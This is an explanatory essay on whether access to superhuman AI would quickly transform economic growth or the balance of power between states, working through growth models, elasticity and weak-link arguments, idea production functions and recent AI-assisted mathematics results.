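# Arguments that access to superhuman AI would not quickly change economic growth or the balance of power

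## The claim and the terms needed to assess it

Superhuman AI is software that does cognitive work, such as research, engineering, planning or management, better than the best humans. Its owners can copy it, so the supply of such workers depends on the number of computers rather than the number of people. Many who build these systems expect them to transform the economy within years. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) collect some of the forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects it could reach 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. A related prediction is that the first state with such systems could dictate terms to all the others. Many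 economists, political scientists and strategists doubt both predictions, and some do so even while accepting all the engineers' claims about the technology.

A thought experiment isolates what they disagree about. Suppose people could use as many digital minds as they liked, each more capable than any human. A digital mind is an AI system that people can copy and that does cognitive work at or above the level of the best humans. The researcher Carl Shulman works through a version of this in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a machine did the work of a top professional on the same power, an hour of that work would cost a fraction of a cent in electricity. The machine would not sleep, study or retire. At $100 an hour, its year of 8,760 hours would come to nearly $900,000 of skilled labour, for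 about $30 of electricity at American household prices. The price of cognitive work would collapse, because nobody would keep paying $100 an hour for something so plentiful. The open question is how everything else would change.

On the limited-impact view, even this abundance would leave growth and the balance of power largely unchanged for decades. On the rapid-change view, it would within years bring very fast growth, a sharp shift in power between states, or both.

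### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that AI will not transform the world soon can mean that superhuman AI will not exist soon, that it will exist but change little, or that it will change a great deal, but slowly. The thought experiment assumes that superhuman AI exists, so the first meaning does not apply.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Fukuyama declines to judge whether superintelligence is possible. He assumes it for the sake of argument, then argues that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds growth back today. Noah Smith, in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, thinks machines smarter than humans are already here, yet observes that people still commute, sit at computers and collect their pay. He nevertheless gives several reasons to expect large gains in productivity. Seeing little change in the first few years would not reveal whether the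 eventual change will be small or is merely slow.

The economists tend to argue that change will be slow, rather than that there will be little of it. Moll and Imas expect the "capabilities explosion" to continue, limit their doubts to the next 10 to 15 years, and decline to argue about 2080. The growth economist Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, with a delay before the large gains. A boom in 2060 would refute the claim that superhuman AI changes little, but it would be consistent with Moll and Imas's position.

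For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to separate disagreement about AI's effects from disagreement about whether the technology will come. They asked economists, AI-company staff, policy researchers and forecasters with strong track records to predict the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less was about the pace of AI. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists who took that as given still forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year in 2050. The scenario is weaker than the thought experiment because it does not give anyone an unlimited supply of minds, but the forecasts show that many economists still expect modest growth after granting most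 of the premise.

### From thinking to power

For digital minds to change growth or the balance of power, better thinking has to lead to discoveries, the discoveries to goods, and the goods to wide use. A state then has to turn the results into power over other states. People who hold the limited-impact view expect trouble at every link:

- Thinking stalls because, beyond the level of the best humans, chaos and missing data limit what any mind can work out.
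- Discovery stalls because experiments take time and new ideas get harder to find.
- Production stalls because some essential tasks still need people, and because energy, materials and factories are scarce.
- Adoption stalls because firms reorganise slowly, regulators and voters object, and customers want some things only from humans.
- Power stalls because rivals catch up or find counters, and because nuclear weapons deter even a much stronger state.

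Fukuyama's best example of how adoption can stall is the city water system. Engineers already know what a good one looks like, but many poor cities still lack one. Residents do not want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, business owners do not want the streets torn up, and in some places armed gangs resell water at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them.

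The sceptics have a logical advantage because a single firm blockage is enough to hold up everything after it. This advantage is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, digital minds would also work on removing the blockages, by designing quicker experiments, better robots and perhaps better bargains with the water workers' union. A blockage removed after fifteen years supports the claim of slow change but not the claim of little change. Second, some routes to power skip most of the chain. A state that uses digital minds to break into a rival's computer networks, for example, needs no new factories or willing customers.

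### Output, productivity and essential tasks

Output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation, and is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). A production function is an equation that relates output to inputs, mainly labour and capital (machines, buildings, software). Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of combined labour and capital, and economists use it as a measure of technology and efficiency. They calculate TFP growth as the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't account for. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3 percent, labour by 1 percent and capital by 3 percent, and that workers receive 60 percent of income and owners of capital 40 percent. Labour then accounts for 0.6 percentage points of output growth (60 percent of 1) and capital for 1.2 (40 percent of 3). The remaining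 1.2 points are TFP growth.

Digital minds could raise output by improving technology, which would increase total factor productivity (TFP). They could also raise output by adding to the number of workers, which national accounts would record largely as more capital, since the minds run on chips. A forecast of low TFP growth therefore doesn't imply a forecast of low economic growth. Shulman's case rests mainly on the additional workers. When a country's population doubles and its stock of equipment catches up, output at least roughly doubles, even if no one becomes smarter.

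Whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of other things depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input or task can stand in for another. Formally, it is the percentage by which buyers shift their mix of two inputs when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. An example with two tasks, design and building, shows why it matters so much. With the formula that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use to introduce the idea, output Y depends on the amount of design D and of building B as follows, where σ is the elasticity:

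Y = (D^ρ + B^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/D + 1/B). Two units of each task give an output of 1. If digital minds multiply design tenfold, to 20 units, while building stays at 2, output rises to 1.82. A hundredfold increase in design raises it to 1.98, and as design grows without limit, output approaches 2, the amount of building. With an elasticity of 2, the hundredfold increase would multiply output about thirtyfold, and output would have no ceiling.

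Every task is essential when the elasticity is below 1. Economists call an essential task a weak link if it improves slowly and so limits total output. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set the elasticity at 0.5 and acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower value. Charles Jones worked on both papers and on *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, so their agreement about weak links is not independent confirmation. The ceiling in the example also holds only while the amount of building stays fixed. If digital minds can run robots that build, the amount of building rises and the ceiling rises with it.

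### Levels and rates of growth

A level effect is a one-time rise in output rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, for example, a one-time increase in research effort produces a larger stock of ideas in the long run, but the stock ends up growing no faster than before. A level effect can look dramatic while it is under way. If digital minds raised output by 20 percent over four years, on top of ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, growth would be nearly 7 percent a year for those four years and then return to 2 percent.

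Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) defines explosive growth as growth at least ten times as fast as today's. The usual threshold is 30 percent a year for world output, which Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces to the researchers Tom Davidson, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. At that rate the world economy doubles every two to three years. The choice of threshold affects the findings. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, but exceeding 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. Accelerating growth, by contrast, means only that the rate keeps rising, sometimes very slowly. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates for half a century and reaches 2.5 percent in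 2075.

Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Few people have a feel for what such rates mean, so Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold rise requires 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they are today.

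| Growth per year | Years to double | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Income after 30 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,620 |

These figures apply if growth jumps to its new rate at once. Moll and Imas point out that it would more likely rise gradually. Growth in later years would then have to be faster to reach the same income by the same date. If income grew by 2 percent a year for the first five years, doubling it by year 15 would take about 6 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise would take almost 25 percent.

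US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year, on average, since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's argument, notes that those 150 years included electrification, the internal combustion engine, aircraft, antibiotics, computers, and the internet. Together these made the average American roughly twenty times as rich. The same rise would take about 65 years at 4.7 percent annual growth and less than 20 years at 16.6 percent.

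Moll and Imas treat growth of 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and say that it "would already be massive". They also list five conditions that must all hold before growth reaches double digits, and Moll has bet money that it will not reach 15 percent in the United States by the end of 2033. Their baseline looks sceptical beside Aschenbrenner's 30 percent, but it is more than twice the normal rate of the past 150 years and is hard to reconcile with any claim that digital minds would leave growth largely unchanged. Even the 3.5 percent that economists forecast for the rapid scenario would make the US economy of 2050 a quarter larger than growth of 2.5 percent would, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues.

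So the two camps disagree partly about what counts as "little". Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute, because an economy that grows fourfold in 30 years is very different from one that grows a hundredfold.

### Why growth and power can come apart

The strongest version of the power claim is that AI would give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates two questions that advocates of an AI race often conflate: whether AI could in principle give a major state such an advantage, and whether the United States could obtain it soon enough to justify the effort. A state might also gain a lead that wins it better terms in negotiations, or even an eventual victory in war, but still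 falls far short of domination.

Fast growth does not by itself produce even the smaller kind of lead, because power is relative. If two states with economies of equal size both grow at 30 percent a year, each is almost fourteen times as large after a decade and neither has gained on the other. If one grows at 30 percent and the other at 2 percent, the first is eleven times the size of the second after ten years and a hundred times its size after nineteen. Shulman warns of this divergence, saying that countries that hold back could find their rivals' economies 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as large as their own. But the lead depends on how long the slower state waits. If it starts growing at 30 percent three years late, the first state's economy remains about twice as large. Growth rates alone cannot be used to determine whether a lead of two to one, or even eleven to one, would be militarily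 decisive against a state with second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike).

Power can also shift while growth stays slow. The atomic bomb transformed the military balance in 1945, but the long-run growth rate of the American economy did not change. Jones gives a reason to expect something similar from AI. When every task is essential, making one vastly better adds little to output, but damaging one can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might therefore add little to GDP but still let an attacker hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

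## Does greater intelligence keep adding useful results?

Thinking is the first step toward useful results, and it may be the first step where further improvement stops helping. In a series of tweets that Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion, the AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more polishing changes little. He contrasts this with the common picture of intelligence as a tower that can always grow taller. He thinks smart individuals have not quite reached the point where more intelligence adds little. Machines will also be faster than people and forget nothing, but in his view people can already get most of those advantages from their tools.

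Greater intelligence may have what economists call diminishing returns, where each increase adds less than the one before. Someone can therefore accept that digital minds are smarter than every human and still doubt that the extra intelligence would be very useful.

### Chaos and missing data

Weather is the usual example. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow exponentially. Suppose errors double every d days, the forecaster starts with an error of ε, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for a time T:

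T = d × log₂(Δ/ε)

If errors double every two days and the starting error is 1/32 of the tolerable one, the forecast lasts 10 days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend it to only 30 days. The gain would be smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storm systems. Finer forecasts also require much more computation. Halving the spacing of a weather model's grid in all three dimensions, and its time step to match, takes 16 times as much computation, so a trillionfold increase allows about ten halvings. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman guesses that an economy a trillion times the size of today's might add a week or so to local storm forecasts.

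Even without chaos, data contain only a limited amount of information. If a weighted coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, someone who always bets on heads is right 60 percent of the time, and even a genius can't do better by studying past tosses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many important tasks have a similar limit and that people already perform close to it. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. The investor Clifford Sosin adds that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts.

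These limits are real but narrower than they first appear. An aircraft designer needs to know the average force of turbulent air on a wing and can ignore the path of each eddy. People are also bad at telling which problems are hopeless. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of communication with little progress, but language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding such laws. Smith calls patterns like those in language "cloud laws", meaning that they are too diffuse for a person to grasp but regular enough for a machine to exploit. He suspects that plasma physics and economics may contain more of them.

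Protein folding may have been a case where greater intelligence found a pattern that people had missed. Amodei points out in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the AI system AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did far better than decades of careful physics modelling. But AlphaFold first needed to learn from protein structures that laboratories had spent those same decades measuring.

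### Whether intelligence is the scarce input

Fukuyama argues that intelligence is not the "binding constraint" on growth, meaning the limit that holds output down. He says humanity already has more collective brainpower than ever before, and that growth depends on building real objects, which designers have to try out and change when they fail. He thinks no amount of superintelligence could simulate materials well enough to skip those steps, and he extends the point to politics with his water-system example.

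The claim that intelligence isn't a limiting input is too strong if taken literally. More of an input that isn't limiting is worth nothing, which is why a factory with idle lathes won't pay for another one. Yet employers pay engineers and managers $100 an hour or more, largely for thinking, so more thinking must be worth something. This is consistent with a weaker claim that the value of extra thinking would fall quickly once thinking became plentiful and other inputs limited output. Simulations can also be useful without being perfect. Car makers run many simulated crashes before they crash a real car, and each prototype they don't have to build saves time.

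The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that the two camps misunderstand each other because people use "intelligence" to mean both individual cognitive ability, roughly what IQ tests measure, and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes the second kind of intelligence. It requires clever individuals, but also factories, instruments, institutions and knowledge from earlier generations.

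Vinding contrasts two simple models of progress. In one, individual cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck, and once machines surpass it the economy could double within months or weeks. In the other, it is one bottleneck among many. Machines overtake people at one skill after another, as they have done for decades, and growth continues much as before. Vinding favours the model with many bottlenecks and gives less than a 20 percent chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year. (That is a much higher bar than explosive growth.)

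His main evidence is historical. People 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and in some groups 15 to 20 percent larger, yet their economy hardly grew. The difference today is our stock of tools and shared knowledge. Computers have also been superhuman at arithmetic and memory for decades, but growth has not sped up.

The comparison with prehistoric people is weaker than it looks, because digital minds would have today's tools and libraries from the first day. The number of people has also grown, from around 10 million to 8 billion by Shulman's figures, so it is hard to separate neatly the effect of better tools from the effect of more people thinking using history alone.

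Shulman also has an answer on computers. Machines now do billions of times as much calculation as human clerks once did, but the value of that calculation is nowhere near a billion times the clerks' wages, because the rest of the economy's tasks did not keep pace. He estimates that each doubling of computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, or 15 percent. As machines take on more kinds of work, he expects that fraction to rise towards a full doubling or more. On Vinding's preferred model it should rise much less, so tracking it could help test the two views.

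AI might also speed up the accumulation of shared knowledge that Vinding stresses. Smith's example is the German firm Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees. Smith imagines a firm that fits its workers and plant with sensors and has AI look for such tricks and test them in quick succession. The AI would need to handle large amounts of data more than it would need to be unusually brilliant. The idea is plausible, but Smith offers no case of a firm that has caught up this way.

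### A middle position

Amodei rejects two extremes. He does not think superhuman AI would transform the world in days, because hardware and experiments take time. He finds it just as implausible that such AI would add very little. He proposes asking about intelligence what economists ask about labour or land, namely how much one more unit would add, given everything else. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. The "marginal returns to intelligence" likewise depend on what else is in short supply, and Amodei names five candidates:

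- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and animals age at their own pace
- data, which particle physicists lack because accelerators produce so little of the kind they need
- complexity and chaos
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- physical laws

Some of these limits weaken over time. Brilliant physicists cannot deduce missing data, but they can help get a bigger accelerator built sooner. Amodei therefore expects that other factors will heavily limit what AI can achieve at first, but that AI will find ways around many of them later.

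Biology is his most detailed case. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

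He gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent is what limits these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them. Many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. The successful projects were also often small and scrappy.

This evidence is suggestive at best. One famous discovery brings a scientist money, equipment and good students, which make another discovery more likely regardless of talent. Biologists also spent part of those 25 years finding out what CRISPR does in bacteria, which required experiments. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has a financial interest in the answer.

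Amodei's forecast already assumes steeply diminishing returns. He imagines millions of digital minds working at 10 to 100 times human speed, the equivalent of at least ten million researchers who never sleep, but he predicts only a tenfold acceleration. Unlike the sceptics, he thinks that much would remain after all the waste. People who expect rapid change can object that he assumes the minds would stay only somewhat smarter than the best humans for a decade. He expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the other limits would blunt the effect.

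### Copies instead of geniuses

Shulman replies to the argument from diminishing returns that his case hardly depends on superhuman quality. He grants the point about weather, but notes that Japan has a far larger economy than Singapore mainly because it has many times as many people doing the same sorts of things. If developers can match the best humans and copy the result, output can grow by duplication, even if the millionth copy forecasts storms no better than the first. Smith similarly argues that a society can build more machine minds whenever it chooses to invest in them, while birth rates limit the number of human minds.

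Shulman does expect some gain from quality on top of this. He says that going from some high school to a university degree and then a graduate degree can double wages and then quadruple them. He finds it plausible that a million years of education would bring 4, 8 or 16 times the typical graduate's wage, though surely not 10,000 times. He adds that chess and Go had some room above the human level, and machines have gone far beyond people in both. In many cases a larger, better-trained model used a few times can also replace a smaller one used many times.

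The duplication step has a gap because a new person can do physical work as well as think. Shulman relies on this point when he explains why cheap arithmetic did so little for growth while extra people do so much, since a larger population expands every kind of work at once. Copied minds without bodies expand only the thinking, so output soon reaches a ceiling where building is essential. His argument therefore depends on robots, or on human workers whom the digital minds can direct. His comparison of Japan with Singapore is also awkward for the argument, because Japan has about twenty times Singapore's population but only seven or eight times its output, which shows that output depends on more than population. His other comparison, a single country whose population and equipment both double, supports him better.

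Copies may also be worth less than the same number of different people, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N advisers each estimate some quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of r. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.1, a million advisers are worth ten independent ones. With 0.5 they are worth two.

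Running more copies of an AI also adds little to the search for new ideas if the copies all think alike. If 500 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. If 500 copies of an AI all think alike and each has a 1 percent chance, the overall chance stays at 1 percent.

How much correlated errors matter depends on the work. A million copies that each write a different program or handle a different patient's paperwork produce a million pieces of work even if they think alike, though the same hidden flaw could appear in all of them. For judgement and discovery the loss could be large, but human experts share textbooks and fashions too. If their errors had a correlation of 0.05, a million experts would be worth only 20 independent advisers, twice as many as the copies in the example. Developers can also train different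 versions on different material, and Amodei expects some groups of copies to specialise. Shulman does not address correlated errors in his reply, and they weaken his case for discovery more than his case for routine output.

Wages are weak evidence for the value of higher-quality thinking. People who finish graduate school were often abler or better connected to begin with, so the schooling did not cause all of the difference in pay. Wages also reflect scarcity, and in the thought experiment skilled thinking is no longer scarce. Still, Shulman's extrapolation is moderate. A million years is 50,000 times as long as 20 years of education, or nearly 16 doublings. To reach 4 to 16 times a graduate's wage, each doubling of education would have to raise the wage by only 9 to 19 percent. If even that proved too optimistic, he could still make the duplication argument without this additional gain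 from quality.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Until recently, most evidence that intelligence above the human level could add useful results came from board games. In the autumn of 2026 it came from mathematics, including problems people had worked on for more than a century. In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are "fatally flawed", in the words of Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

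Matrix multiplication is the most instructive case because OpenAI released both a better method than people had found and a proof of the limit. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. Mathematicians lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. On 2 October OpenAI released a proof that 2.25 is achievable, and on 24 November it released a proof that no lower exponent is.

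Once they knew where to look, several mathematicians soon found their own proofs that an exponent of 2.25 is achievable. Shpilka (2026) wrote up the method for colleagues before the end of October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

Both sides can cite this result. Decades of slow human progress had not brought the field to its limit, so a plateau in human performance is poor evidence that a limit is near. But OpenAI's second proof, which it also put into a form that a computer can check, rules out any method below 2.25, so no amount of intelligence could find one. The practical gain is also small. For tables with 10,000 rows, the drop from 2.371 to 2.25 would cut the work to about a third even if the new method had no extra overhead, and Maier expects no change to practical computing.

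AI made progress in stages on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. During the summer, Anthropic asked its model Claude to attempt it. Claude failed but improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of certain points, the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, lie where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent. In October, AI proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, and human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

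The full proof came on 20 November from the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The result is therefore better evidence of what a person can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

These proofs count heavily against the idea that human teams were already close to the best possible, at least in mathematics. It is less clear why the machines did better. Some of the advantage may come from deeper insight, and some from making far more attempts, faster and with a better memory. Chollet could accept the second explanation and still hold that intelligence itself has little room to improve. The distinction hardly matters for growth, since a solved problem is equally useful either way.

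Mathematics is unusual in how easily people can check an answer. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of code, which humans cannot read, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). A program called Lean can still check every step, and two organisations that work on Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. With a checker like that, a digital mind can fail a million times and still identify the one attempt that works. It can also practise against the checker and improve. Correlated errors do less harm because the checker rejects wrong answers, but the checker cannot supply an idea that none of the copies has had.

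Software comes close to these conditions because programmers can run tests in minutes. Chip designers can simulate much of a circuit before anyone makes it. Finding out whether a drug works against ageing may take decades. Even within physics, the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not extend the storm forecast by a day, although weather models rely on related equations. An adviser who predicts how a rival government will respond to a blockade can test that prediction only once, perhaps years later, when the lesson may no longer apply.

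## Does more research effort bring proportionally faster discovery?

Even in fields where answers are easy to check, a thousand times as many digital minds would not necessarily make discoveries a thousand times as fast. Some would duplicate each other's work, and once the easy problems had gone, the rest would take longer. Growth theorists describe both effects with the idea production function, an equation that relates the pace of discovery to research effort and existing knowledge:

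dA/dt = q × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the amount research adds to it each year. In models of the whole economy, A stands for technology in general, which economists track through TFP. In models of AI research, A stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers adjusted for skill and equipment, and q is a constant that sets the scale.

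The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises the pace by only 41 percent, and doubling the pace takes four times the effort. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new discovery. When φ is above zero, past discoveries on balance make new ones easier, as better microscopes do for biologists. When it is below zero, each discovery makes the next one harder, because researchers have already found the easiest ones.

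Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, q × R^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. To keep ideas growing at a steady rate g, research effort has to grow at the rate g(1 − φ)/λ.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, which later won him a Nobel Prize, in effect sets both exponents to 1. Doubling the number of researchers would then permanently double the growth rate. Recent history does not fit this prediction. According to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the American think tank Economic Innovation Group, the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth was historically weak.

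In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb argued that ideas are getting harder to find, which has become the standard explanation. Their best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Maintaining that pace took 18 times as much research effort by the time of their study as it had in 1971. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, and they found similar declines in research productivity in many other industries.

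Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and three colleagues offer a different explanation for the slowdown. Using more than four decades of data on research spending, patents and growth at American firms, they found that firms now get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and turn ideas into growth about as well as they used to. They attribute the slowdown to trends that affect all firms alike, whatever research they do. EIG suggests several possible causes, including a slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, slower growth of the labour force, and incumbents that use political connections to hold off competitors.

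Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measures. Bloom and his colleagues measure the percentage improvement that a given research effort brings. If researchers kept adding the same number of ideas to a growing stock, ideas per researcher would hold steady while the percentage improvement fell. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Fort and her colleagues also find that ideas still raise a firm's growth rate about as much as before. But a firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals, so a patent could remain just as useful to its owner while adding less to the economy.

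If Bloom and his colleagues are right, adding researchers is still the remedy for slow growth, and digital minds would make that expensive remedy cheap. But digital minds could produce plenty of ideas and growth might still disappoint if Fort and her colleagues are right. On their account, discovery faces one less obstacle, but firms have more trouble adopting what others have discovered.

### A thousandfold increase in effort

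An invented example shows how much the two exponents matter. (The figures are an illustration and do not come from any of the studies.) Suppose φ is −2 and the stock of ideas is growing by 1 percent a year. Digital minds then raise research effort a thousandfold overnight, and it stays at the new level. If the stock starts at 1, its size after t years is:

A(t) = (1 + 3 × 0.01 × 1000^λ × t)^(1/3)

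| Stock of ideas (start = 1) | Effort unchanged | Effort × 1,000, λ = 1 | Effort × 1,000, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.01 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| After 5 years | 1.05 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| After 10 years | 1.09 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| After 30 years | 1.24 | 9.7 | 3.1 |

If λ is 1, knowledge triples in the first year, but its growth then slows sharply. By year ten, knowledge is growing at about 3 percent a year, whether λ is 1 or 0.5. No fixed amount of effort could raise growth in year ten above 3.3 percent, because faster early progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The thousandfold increase therefore has a level effect, meaning that it permanently enlarges the stock of ideas but does not permanently raise its growth rate. The stock eventually becomes ten times as large as it would have been without the increase if λ is 1, and about three times as large if λ is 0.5.

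If productivity rose in line with ideas, the case with λ at 0.5 would bring productivity growth averaging 8 percent a year for a decade, compared with less than 1 percent without the extra effort. So even this severe form of the claim that ideas get harder to find does not by itself support the limited-impact view. Someone who expects modest growth also has to argue that researchers get in each other's way much more than this (a λ of 0.25 would bring average growth down to about 3 percent), or that something between discovery and economic growth blocks the gains.

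Past growth provides little information about λ, because when research effort and knowledge both grow steadily, the data identify only the ratio of their growth rates, λ/(1 − φ). That ratio is one third if λ is 1 and φ is −2, or if λ is 0.5 and φ is −0.5, so both pairs fit the same history equally well. But after a sudden thousandfold increase in effort, the stock of knowledge would reach 6.7 times its starting level in ten years with the first pair and 3.2 times with the second. Economists have never observed an increase of that size, so any forecast of its effects requires a long extrapolation.

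### When research produces more researchers

The example assumes that effort jumps once and then stays put. Automated AI research could behave differently, because its product is better AI. More efficient software lets a company run more digital researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the software again. If the number of researchers rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

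dA/dt = constant × A^(λ + φ)

Growth now accelerates whenever λ + φ is greater than 1. If the sum is 1.2, each doubling of A takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many would fit into less than four years, which modellers call a singularity. In practice, growth would slow as software neared its physical limits. If the sum is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last and the feedback gradually fades.

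The same test is more convenient with the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which researchers call r. It measures how many times technology doubles when total research effort to date doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) collect estimates of r for software that range from 0.8 in computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For AI software, they favour a value around 1 or slightly higher, and they put the chance that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50 percent. They describe the paper as a rough note, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

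Ideas can get harder to find even while r is well above 1. Moore's law, the classic evidence that ideas get harder to find, is an example. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times, which implies an r of about 5. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from a similar figure for chip technology and, after several adjustments, arrive at about 4. Semiconductor research did need more and more people, but if chips had been able to do that research themselves, progress would have supplied the extra researchers faster than the problems got harder.

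Most technologies do not produce their own researchers, but they can speed up one another's development. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, when these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Tom Davidson also worked on the 2025 note.

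The exact condition uses a table of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage by which progress in one technology (or the build-up of one input, such as chips) speeds up when another technology or input increases by 1 percent. The growth rate keeps rising if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a number that summarises how strongly all the effects reinforce each other, is above 1.

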